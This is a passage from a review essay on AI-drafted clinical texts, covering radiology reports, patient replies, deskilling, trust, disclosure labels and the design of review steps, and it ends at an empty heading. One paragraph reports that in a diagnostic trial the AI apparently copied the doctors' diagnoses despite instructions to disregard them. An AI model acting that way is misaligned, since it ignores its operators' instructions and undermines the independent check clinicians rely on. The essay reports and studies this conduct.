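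The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents searched the literature and extracted the results, found much the same for generative AI in October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The second comparison is a little unfair to the combination, because it uses whichever of the two scored higher in each experiment. Chance sometimes inflates that score, and a hospital has to choose before it knows the scores. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but most clinicians don't work with drafts that way.

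Medical studies have found similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, physicians scored 74% on difficult written cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the margin of error was so wide that either could have been much better.

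The experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do with AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included any participants who were told after each case whether they had been right. When the AI explained its answers, human–AI combinations tended to beat the better partner alone by 0.3 with this feedback and to fall short by 0.31 without it. None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so other differences between them could explain the result. Clinicians who check drafts usually lack this feedback, since a radiologist, for example, may never hear whether a patient had the disease.

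### Should some drafts go out unchecked?

If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, and clinicians make its answers worse on average, the obvious conclusion is to let the AI work alone. This argument gets stronger as models improve, because checking a draft is better than sending it unedited only if clinicians remove more serious errors than they add, by the earlier formula for errors in final texts. Suppose they catch half of the serious errors. If 2% of drafts contain one, clinicians remove 100 errors in 10,000 texts. If a better model makes serious errors in only 0.1% of drafts, they remove five, and the check does more harm than good if they add six.

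Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best way to divide the work in their experiment was to give most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The AI did best alone when it gave a very low probability of disease, and radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain. But the calculation treats each abnormality as a separate case. A radiologist who leaves one abnormality to the AI still has to open the X-ray to check for the others, so a hospital would save time only if it could leave the whole X-ray to the AI.

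AI already works alone on some narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial in which an autonomous system checked 900 people with diabetes for eye damage. It detected 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. In breast screening, radiologists have handed over only part of the task. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers found between screenings, a sign of what the readers had missed, were no more common than with standard reading by two radiologists. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone.

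The reason to keep a clinician is to catch errors that are rare, severe or dependent on information the AI lacks. Such errors barely change an average, as the invented splint example shows. Giving the AI better access to records will prevent some of them. MAIRA-X, for example, already receives the referring doctor's reason for the X-ray, which the AI in Agarwal's experiment did not. But the AI will still lack information that nobody recorded, such as something a patient said on the way out.

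Radiologists also seem to improve on the AI when it finds nothing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied AI detection of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, in live use. Radiologists accepted negative AI results more readily than positive ones. But later scans were more likely to support them when they diagnosed a clot despite a negative result than when they rejected a positive one. This matters because hospitals would be most tempted to leave scans with negative results to the AI. The disease and software were different from those in Agarwal's experiment, so both findings may be right.

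A clinician is a poor safeguard against a model that fails across many patients. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. It missed two thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not work out these error rates because they saw one alert at a time.

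For now, the evidence for using AI without a clinician's check is strongest for narrow questions where a large trial has counted the cases the AI missed. A radiology report or a reply to a patient can go wrong in many more ways, and the studies of drafts are far too small to show how often an unchecked draft would cause serious harm.

### What happens to skills that clinicians stop using?

Clinicians can catch an AI's errors only if they keep the skills to do the work themselves. The main evidence that they may lose these skills comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on live video. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists (doctors who perform the procedure) at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies.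 In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI.

That is a large drop in a short time, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. The study was not randomized, and the patients examined without the AI after it was introduced may have differed from earlier patients.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

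| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate without AI was about the same after the period of AI use as before it, in an analysis that adjusted for differences between endoscopists, some of whom performed few colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced group's rate didn't change significantly at any point. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that nobody lost or gained skill at working without AI.

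The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced group, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The result is less reassuring about beginners, who performed many more colonoscopies during the study and might have been expected to improve. The trial had no group that practised without AI, so it can't show whether beginners would have learned more without it.

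These findings may not apply to AI drafts, since neither colonoscopy study involved a written draft. An endoscopist with AI still steers the instrument, searches the bowel and decides what each mark means. A draft also names, interprets and describes the finding, so a clinician who relies on it can leave more skills unused. But a radiologist who carefully searches every image before reading the draft may lose very little. In a search updated in August 2026, Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

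Trainees may be more at risk than experienced clinicians because they could fail to learn a skill in the first place. A resident who writes a preliminary report has to search the image unprompted, decide which findings matter, commit to a diagnosis and explain it. A resident who edits an AI draft practises checking and rewording but may get little practice in those other skills. In Khoobi's study, AI brought novices up to the level of more experienced residents, but the session with AI came last, so the study didn't test how they performed without AI afterwards. The McGill trial tested surgical students without feedback, but only on the same day.

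A resident who always sees the draft first also never finds out how often they would have been right alone. When the attending corrects the report, the resident may not be able to tell which mistakes were the AI's and which were their own. If Martin is right about calibration, these residents will later find it harder to judge when to overrule a draft. If a hospital then compared its edited drafts only with what these doctors could write alone, it might see the drafts' advantage grow even if the model had not improved.

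## Do clinicians and patients trust AI drafts, and should they?

Radiologists leave more AI drafts unedited as they get used to them. People often prefer AI-written replies to doctors' replies, though they like the same reply less if they think a machine wrote it. Few studies have tested whether the drafts deserve this trust.

### Three things that studies call trust

Some researchers ask people how much confidence they have in AI drafts. Others observe clinicians and count using a draft or leaving it unedited as a sign of trust. Very few measure appropriate reliance, because doing so requires knowing which drafts were correct.

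These measures can conflict. Most physicians in Biro's study called the drafts safe after missing most of the planted errors. Many clinicians who answer patients' messages say that drafts lighten the work, but they use only about one in five.

Even a clinician's behaviour doesn't show whether their trust is justified. Suppose two radiologists receive the same 100 drafts, of which 70 are correct and 30 contain an error, and each leaves 60 unedited.

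| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts left unedited | 58 | 42 |
| Wrong drafts left unedited | 2 | 18 |
| Correct drafts edited | 12 | 28 |
| Wrong drafts edited | 28 | 12 |

Radiologist B accepts 60% of the correct drafts and 60% of the wrong ones, and would do just as well by picking drafts at random. If both radiologists grow more confident and accept 70 drafts instead of 60, Radiologist A might add ten correct ones, which saves time and harms nobody. Radiologist B, still choosing no better than chance, would add seven correct drafts and three wrong ones. A hospital that tracked only the acceptance rate would see the same progress in both.

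### Accepting more drafts

*Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues (*Journal of the American College of Radiology*, September 2025), is the source of the best-known figures on growing acceptance. Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches, starting from drafts by KARA-CXR, a research model from Kakao Brain. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the share of drafts they approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. The numbers of readers and X-rays are almost the same as in Hong's study of AIRead, so the two papers may share some data and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

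If the batches were equal in size, the rise is about six more unedited drafts in a batch of 108. An easier last batch is unlikely to explain it. The radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones, so the share of normal X-rays would have had to be 34 percentage points higher in the last batch than in the first. The model presumably stayed the same, so the change was probably in the radiologists. They may have stopped rewording sentences that were already correct, or stopped looking as carefully. Either would also explain why they got faster.

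Data on accuracy could help distinguish these explanations, but there is little of it. Hong and colleagues write that the radiologists' growing comfort "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports", which is weaker than saying that accuracy held. Two other radiologists scored the reports, and their median scores for quality and agreement stayed stable for normal X-rays but varied significantly for abnormal ones, where a missed error matters most. The six extra approvals per batch are harmless if those drafts had only stylistic flaws, but saving six seconds per X-ray doesn't justify them if even one draft missed a tumour.

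The lower acceptance rate for abnormal X-rays looks like good judgement, since Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes the model as stronger on straightforward cases. The rate could also be lower because drafts for abnormal X-rays have more sentences that a radiologist might want to reword. If a draft omitted an abnormality and the radiologist missed it too, the draft would still count as accepted.

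A healthy acceptance rate for AI drafts is well below 100%, because radiologists also find fault with one another's reports. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, reviewers applying a strict standard accepted 66.8% of AI reports and 75.7% of radiologists' reports. The AI reports identified 81.2% of the X-rays with an abnormality that needed follow-up, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists' reports. But the AI reports correctly cleared only 81% of the other X-rays, compared with 93.6% for the radiologists' reports.

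These rates show why it is a poor policy to trust or distrust everything a model reports. If 200 of 1,000 X-rays need follow-up, the AI reports would identify 162 of them and the radiologists' reports 119. But the AI reports would also raise 152 false alarms, compared with 51 from the radiologists' reports. A radiologist who ignored the AI would miss 43 more true findings, and one who believed everything it reported would raise about 100 more false alarms. Most of the radiologists in the study said that AI reports were not yet reliable enough to replace their own. The false alarms are consistent with that view, but it would be a bad reason to ignore a finding they hadn't noticed themselves.

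### Seven outputs in ten

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) asked health professionals how much they check AI drafts. They surveyed physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly for referral letters and discharge papers. Nearly nine in ten of these 56 used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, rather than a tool built into the medical record.

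On average, the regular users said they checked 70.3% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Almost two thirds (64.3%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if nobody had corrected it.

Clinicians catch fewer errors when they check only some drafts. Someone who finds 80% of the errors in the drafts they check, but checks only 70% of drafts, catches 56% of all errors if unchecked drafts contain as many errors on average as checked ones. They would catch a larger share if they skipped mainly safe drafts, such as a translated appointment letter. Stoiacovici and colleagues say they can't tell from their survey whether clinicians were choosing sensibly in this way or being complacent. The survey also doesn't show that unchecked text went into the record unchanged, since a clinician may skim a draft and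 still fix it.

The regular users' average trust in the accuracy of the output was only 44 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 73% worried about factual errors, almost the same share as among the other respondents. They saved an estimated 26 minutes a day, and some may have decided that a full check would take too much of that time.

People who trusted the output more checked less of it (a rank correlation of −0.31, where −1 would mean that the most trusting always checked least). Those who had met a serious error checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who hadn't. Stoiacovici and colleagues consider it plausible that a bad experience teaches people to check. The cause could also run the other way, because people who check more will find more errors. Clinicians who seldom check will therefore see few mistakes and have little reason to start checking more.

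All these figures are self-reported, and people probably overstate how carefully they check. The survey also comes from a single hospital, where only about one in five respondents knew of any official guidance on these tools. Clinicians with a built-in drafting system and a clear policy may behave differently.

### Whose reply do people prefer?

Patients can't check a reply against their chart the way a clinician can, so their trust depends largely on how the reply reads and who they think wrote it. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) varied these two factors separately at Duke University's health system in late 2023. They showed 1,455 members of its patient advisory committee imaginary exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians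 wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians then changed minimally. The researchers labeled each reply as written by a human or by AI, or left it unlabeled, and some of the labels were deliberately false.

People preferred the AI's replies, rating them on five-point scales 0.30 points higher than doctors' replies for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. But labelling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labelling it as human-written, and by 0.09 compared with no label. The label's effect did not detectably depend on who had actually written the reply, so a correctly labelled AI reply should still score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a correctly labelled doctor's reply. The seriousness of the topic made no clear difference to the label's effect either.

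*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) found the same pattern with larger effects. Each of 1,454 people recruited online read one of 65 questions from a public forum where doctors answer strangers, along with a reply by either a doctor or ChatGPT. The table shows how much they trusted the reply, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Reader believed a physician wrote it | Reader believed a chatbot wrote it |
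|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| A physician wrote it | 3.12 | 2.76 |

Changing the supposed author shifted trust by 0.36 points, and changing the text shifted it by 0.82. Empathy ratings also depended more on the text than on the supposed author. The text effect is partly due to effort, since independent raters found the doctors' replies much more hurried. The effect of the supposed author is less certain than it looks, because Ruben and colleagues kept only people who correctly recalled the supposed author. Of those, 978 were told a physician was replying and only 476 were told it was a chatbot. If the two groups started out equal, many people may not have noticed or believed that a chatbot was answering, and those who did may have had stronger views about chatbots.

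Unlike either of those experiments, *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used clinicians' replies to their own patients, taking 59 messages and the original replies from Stanford's medical records. Thirty volunteers rated their satisfaction at 3.96 out of 5 for AI replies and 3.05 for clinicians' replies. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, about two sentences, while the AI's averaged 1,471. Satisfaction rose with length for clinicians' replies but not for the AI's. People may therefore mostly dislike very short answers, in which case a clinician could shorten a long draft considerably without disappointing the patient.

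Satisfaction with a reply is no evidence that it is medically sound. In the Stanford study, volunteers were most satisfied with the AI's cardiology answers, while clinicians rated its endocrinology answers highest for quality and empathy. The volunteers' scores for the two specialties were close (4.09 and 4.00), so the mismatch is weak evidence, but nothing suggests that laypeople can detect a clinical error in a kindly worded reply.

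The preference for AI text also depends on what it is compared with. A clinician's explanation of a particular patient's case is stronger competition than two sentences from a busy doctor. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, patients at an emergency eye clinic read two explanations of their own case, one from a clinician and one from GPT-5, without knowing which was which. They rated the clinician's text more empathic by 0.33 points out of 5, rated the two about equally for trust and satisfaction, and split roughly evenly when they chose a favourite. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that AI replies often scored higher for empathy, but it includes a Chinese study on autism in which people found physicians' answers more useful.

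### Doctors who mention AI

People also think less of a doctor who uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements mentioned using AI for administrative work, which is probably the closest match to drafting letters and notes. In those cases, ratings of trustworthiness fell from 3.88 to 3.66 out of 5, and willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32. Competence and empathy ratings also fell. These effects are small, and patients who have known their doctor for years might not care about AI use, since they have more to judge by than an advertisement.

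Patients' trust seems to depend more on how a doctor uses AI than on whether they use it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two German experiments in which 489 and 570 people imagined visiting an eye doctor. In the first experiment, participants trusted the doctor's decision less when the AI had suggested a diagnosis (5.00 out of 7) than when it had only highlighted features in the image (5.37). Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly.

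In the second experiment, this loss of trust appeared when the doctor looked at the image and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor judged the image first. In their comments, participants worried that a wrong AI output would bias the doctor, and the mammography and aneurysm experiments suggest this worry was justified. A pre-filled radiology report has both features that lowered trust, because it proposes a diagnosis and the radiologist can read it before forming an opinion.

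### Is a reviewed message the clinician's own?

Telling patients that AI was used loses some goodwill, so hospitals have to decide whether to do it. American informed-consent law doesn't require disclosure in most cases, as the legal scholar Sara Gerke explains in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), so the argument is largely ethical.

One view is that a message belongs to the clinician who reviewed and sent it, whatever software helped to write it. Doctors already use templates and other shortcuts without telling anyone. Mello, Char and Xu (2025) point out in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* that clinicians don't usually tell patients about automatic electrocardiogram readers, even though these affect treatment. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they also caution that disclosing every tool could overwhelm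 patients and erode trust.

Some patients don't think clinicians need their permission to use AI. One man interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools was none of his business. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus-group study, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) argues that patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and data, but less clear claims over the tools a clinician thinks with.

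The opposing view is that patients have a right to know where the information about their health comes from. Cavalier and colleagues argue that hiding it would worsen a power imbalance that already favours clinicians, and that doing right by patients involves more than satisfying them. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, an essay on informed consent, adds that answering questions truthfully isn't enough, because a patient who doesn't suspect that AI is involved won't ask. The Duke results support this. People rated unlabelled replies about the same as replies with a human label, probably because they assumed a person had written them. If so, a hospital that sends AI drafts without a label leaves many patients wrongly believing that a person wrote them.

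The plumber comparison also works less well for messages than for scans. A patient who reads "I'm so sorry you're going through this" learns about the doctor's attitude as well as the illness. In Ruben's experiment, ChatGPT's replies scored 3.65 for empathy when readers credited them to a physician and 3.30 when they credited them to a chatbot. Part of the comfort came from believing that a doctor had chosen the words. When AI drafts such a sentence, it is arguably true only if the doctor reads it and means it before sending it.

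So whether a reviewed message is the clinician's own depends on how well the clinician reviewed it. Many physicians in Biro's study sent flawed drafts unedited, and the Romanian professionals didn't check every output line by line. A clinician may have read an unedited draft carefully, but these results make it hard to treat a signature as proof that the message is the clinician's own.

AI labels did no serious damage in these studies, which weakens the case against disclosure. At Duke, 78% of people were satisfied with replies that carried an AI label, compared with 81% for unlabelled ones, and Cavalier and colleagues conclude that dissatisfaction is no reason to withhold disclosure. The loss of trust in the other experiments was larger but still modest. Participants in those experiments were imagining themselves as patients, though, and a real patient waiting for news about a tumour might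 react more strongly.

Opponents of disclosure can still fairly object that a label doesn't help patients decide which messages to doubt. In both the Duke experiment and Ruben's, the AI label lowered ratings of doctors' replies about as much as ratings of AI replies. People became slightly more suspicious of both kinds of reply, which is not appropriate reliance. A label might be more useful if it prompted patients to question an odd dose or an answer that ignored their symptoms, but these experiments measured opinions of the replies, not whether anyone noticed a mistake.

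UC San Diego Health's governance committee debated whether a label on AI-drafted messages might worry patients needlessly, then decided to use one. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, its messages state that part of the text "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named physician. This tells patients that a person checked the text, but the claim that it was edited is false whenever the physician sends the draft unchanged.

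At Duke, Cavalier's team asked participants to rank five possible labels. A third of those who answered put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke is adopting it. It was the shortest of the five and gives the doctor most of the credit, so it may have been popular because it reassured people. The label is accurate when the doctor wrote the reply and the software tidied it up, but when the doctor approved an AI draft after a few seconds, it leaves the patient believing much the same as no label would.

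## How should the checking step be designed?

Fully checking an AI draft can take as long as writing the text from scratch, so a hospital that wants to save time safely has to make checking faster without missing more errors. Designers have proposed many ways to do this, but clinicians have tried only a few, mostly in simulations.

### What a full check costs

The physicians in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* had good conditions for checking, with each section of text beside a chart of the data behind it, all on one page. An LLM had drafted 24 reports on patients with chronic diseases from their medication lists, home measurements and conversations. The three physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found no serious safety problem. They rated the time saved from 1 to 10, where 5 meant the same as writing such reports by hand,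 their usual practice, which takes 15 minutes or more. The average rating was 4.79, with individual averages of 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38.

The paper calls this an "accountability paradox". A physician who is responsible for every sentence has to check every sentence, however good the drafts are. Nobody timed the reviews, so the physicians may have saved a few minutes without noticing, but the explanation makes sense. A draft saves the physician only the composing and typing. The physician still has to read the patient's data, then read the draft and match it to the data, whereas someone who writes the report already knows where each sentence came from.

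In *Editing with AI*, almost all the time saved came from drafts that the doctors didn't edit. Nine Indian ophthalmologists answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another could edit an AI draft by hand, and another could tell the AI what to change. Writing from scratch took 52 seconds on average, and working from an editable draft took 28. But the doctors left 110 of the 144 editable drafts unchanged. The 34 they edited took an average of 50 seconds, almost as long as writing from scratch, so the other 110 must have taken about 21 seconds each.

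Approving more drafts unchanged is therefore the easiest way both to save time and to let errors through. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, but left a draft's advice of one week unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

### Links from the draft to the evidence

Checking might go faster if each sentence linked to its source. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) describes a design for this. Software would store every measurement, outlined lesion and comparison with an earlier scan as a separate object, and sentences in the report would link to these objects. A radiologist who doubted the size of a lung nodule could click on the number and see the nodule with the measuring line across it. The design comes from a company in Dubai, and its creators have not tested it on radiologists or patients.

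Kazemzadeh and Naderi acknowledge that a normal finding often has no object to link to. For example, the evidence for "no pneumothorax" is the whole edge of both lungs. Links should help radiologists find invented content and wrong details, but they would do little about omissions. They could even make omissions harder to catch if radiologists moved from link to link and stopped searching the rest of the image. Similarly, the Nottingham readers looked slightly less at cancers the AI hadn't marked.

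Drafts based on text are easier to link to their sources, because they can quote them word for word. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests medical answers in steps that a hospital could copy. A program picks out the factual claims, checks that each has a quotation, searches the source for those exact words, and judges whether the quotation alone supports the claim. The search is almost error-free, but the last step takes judgement. For example, a draft might tell a patient to stop taking a drug and quote "stop" from a note that says to stop it only on the morning of a scan. This wrong advice would pass the search because the quoted word does appear in the note.

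An LLM can make this judgement only if it has the source. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), three LLMs scored 108 answers about rare diseases, partly on how well a reader could verify them. The LLMs had no material to check the citations against, so their scores reflected how plausible the citations looked. A link also can't show that the source is out of date.

The chronic-disease pilot comes closest to a clinical test of linking. Its physicians rated how easily they could find information at 5.08, almost the same as for their normal practice. The pilot didn't test a version without the charts, so the charts may still have made checking easier.

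### Which drafts to show, and in whose words

Hospitals can avoid some checking by not showing drafts that clinicians are unlikely to use. The cataract study gives a rough idea of when a draft is worth reading. A draft that the doctor approved saved about 31 seconds compared with writing. A draft that the doctor reads and throws away costs at most the 21 seconds it took to read and approve one. Drafts then save time overall if

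share of drafts approved > 21 ÷ (21 + 31), or about 40%

The threshold would be lower if doctors could dismiss a bad draft at a glance, and higher if the drafts they approved answered questions that were quick to answer anyway. A hospital could work out the threshold for each type of message and switch off drafting for types where clinicians rarely reach it. NYU's software drafted replies to messages that needed none, and drafting for those messages would have been easy to switch off first.

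Software can also signal when its output is unreliable. Researchers presented a system that does this for mammograms at the RSNA's 2026 meeting. According to Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, mean sensitivity was 95% with the system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The improvement probably won't be the same size in ordinary screening. With standard AI, only 71.1% of the mammograms called clear were free of cancer, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than the five or six per 1,000 women that screening usually finds. A written draft would need a separate signal for each statement, because a draft can be right about the heart but wrong about a catheter.

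Many edits only adapt a sound draft to local practice. The ophthalmologists changed prices from dollars to rupees and replaced the name of one surgical technique with another more common in India. They also cut a six-hour fast to the two hours their patients need under local anaesthetic. A hospital could put such facts into the prompt once instead of leaving every doctor to correct the drafts.

Personal style is harder to standardize. One ophthalmologist wanted to tailor advice on swimming to whether the patient used a pool or a village well. Another pointed out that hospitals want all their surgeons to give the same date for a follow-up visit. A hospital can meet both needs by setting the medical content and having the software learn each doctor's tone and preferred length. Seegmiller and colleagues also recommend such personalization, but a draft that sounds like the doctor's own writing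 gives the doctor fewer reasons to edit it, even when its content is wrong.

### Typing a correction or asking for it

The cataract study is also a direct comparison of two ways to edit.

| | Written from scratch | Draft edited by hand | Draft edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, all answers | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Average time, edited answers only | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
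| Drafts edited | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average length of answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Answers that colleagues rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Answers based on either kind of draft were more accurate, complete and safe than answers written from scratch, though some of those written from scratch may have lost points for being so short. Doctors found giving the AI instructions least demanding, but it was slow when a draft needed work. They gave 134 instructions for 51 answers, and two answers took seven attempts each. Five times, the AI did the wrong thing, such as deleting the second sentence instead of the third.

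Whenever the AI rewrites a draft, it may change a sentence that the doctor has already checked. The study's software reduced this risk by highlighting additions in green and showing deletions in red strikethrough, which the doctors said helped them notice mistakes quickly. Hand editing had a milder problem, in that nine of the hand-edited answers contained clumsy phrasing, punctuation errors or bad grammar that the AI would have corrected.

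Hand editing seems the better default for deletions and small corrections at a desk. Giving the AI instructions suits adding new content that has to fit into the text, and working on a phone. Three doctors did one session on their phones, where moving a cursor is awkward, and all three preferred giving instructions. A good editing tool would offer both options, along with a button to delete the draft and start again.

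### Who commits first

A clinician who forms a view before seeing the draft should be harder to mislead. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of work with 70 American doctors, who diagnosed up to six written cases with help from a customized version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The AI could also show both groups a table of where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor.

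Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. They also took about a minute less per case (631 seconds versus 688), but that difference was not statistically significant.

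These results favour drafting first, but relying on the AI was usually a good idea in this trial, because it scored 87% alone, while the doctors who answered first had scored 75% before they saw its analysis. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial can't show which order helps doctors notice a wrong answer. Relying on the AI in the same way would have served a physician badly in Biro's experiment.

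Doctors who went first also didn't get a fully independent opinion from the AI, because they pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in a matched sample where the AI went first. The AI probably copied them, despite instructions to disregard the doctor's views. A better design would have the AI write its draft before it receives the clinician's opinion and keep the draft hidden until the clinician has committed to a view.

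Having doctors answer before they see the AI's analysis also leaves a record of what they thought without help. In this trial, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the analysis and fell in 12. A hospital can't make this comparison if its clinicians always see the AI's draft first.

If radiologists had to write a full report before seeing the draft, drafting would save no time. They could more quickly mark the image as normal or abnormal, or name the main findings, before the draft appears. The draft would still save them typing, but they would lose any time they now save by looking at the image less. None of the trials of radiology drafts tested this, although it would be simple to try.

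Another way to keep clinicians thinking is to offer them options instead of a finished answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 critical care physicians and six difficult cases. Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions without AI, 56.3% when the AI recommended a single treatment, 47.9% when it listed two or three to consider, and 42.9% when it listed treatments to avoid.

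The single recommendation worked best even though following it every time would have given an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to the recommended one but better. However, poor advice drew them towards the AI's exact plan about as strongly as good advice did, and their advantage over unaided physicians could be due to chance. Correcting one dose is also simpler than correcting a page of text, but the experiment gives no reason to think that offering several possible drafts would be safer than offering one clear draft.

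### When AI checks the human

The clinician can instead write the draft and have the AI check it for mistakes. This loses the time that AI drafting saves, but the clinician still searches the image and forms a diagnosis unaided.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested an LLM as a checker on 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior ones had reviewed them, but 4.6% still contained an error recognizable from the text alone, such as an impression that denied a fracture described in the findings. The LLM flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct, so it raised about one false alarm per 200 reports.

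The researchers also gave 300 of the faulty reports to three radiologists. The LLM correctly classified 320 of the 335 errors in about six seconds per report. The most experienced radiologist classified 223 correctly and the least experienced 152, and each took about a minute per report. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because they got no credit for noticing an error but putting it in the wrong category, and they didn't have the images they would normally use.

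A checker like this would be useful after a radiologist has edited an AI draft. If the radiologist adds a pneumothorax to the findings but forgets to change the impression, the report contains the kind of contradiction the checker detects. But if the draft misses the pneumothorax and the radiologist accepts the draft, the findings and impression match, so a text-only checker won't flag the error. To catch it, a person or separate image software has to check the image again.

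AI can also help teach residents who write their own drafts. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare residents' breast-imaging reports with the versions that attendings signed. On 100 pairs of reports, it agreed with the majority of four attendings 90.5% of the time on whether the resident had missed or added an important finding. It agreed 78.3% of the time on the use of technical terms, which the human readers also disagreed about more often. Attendings and residents found 87% of the feedback helpful, but the study didn't test whether the residents' later reports improved.

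Most of this feedback depends on the attending's final version, so it comes too late to prevent an error. One check needs only the resident's draft, because it tests whether the BI-RADS category fits the description. It matched the attendings' judgement 90.4% of the time and could run before the attending opens the report.

### Checks before the clinician sees the draft

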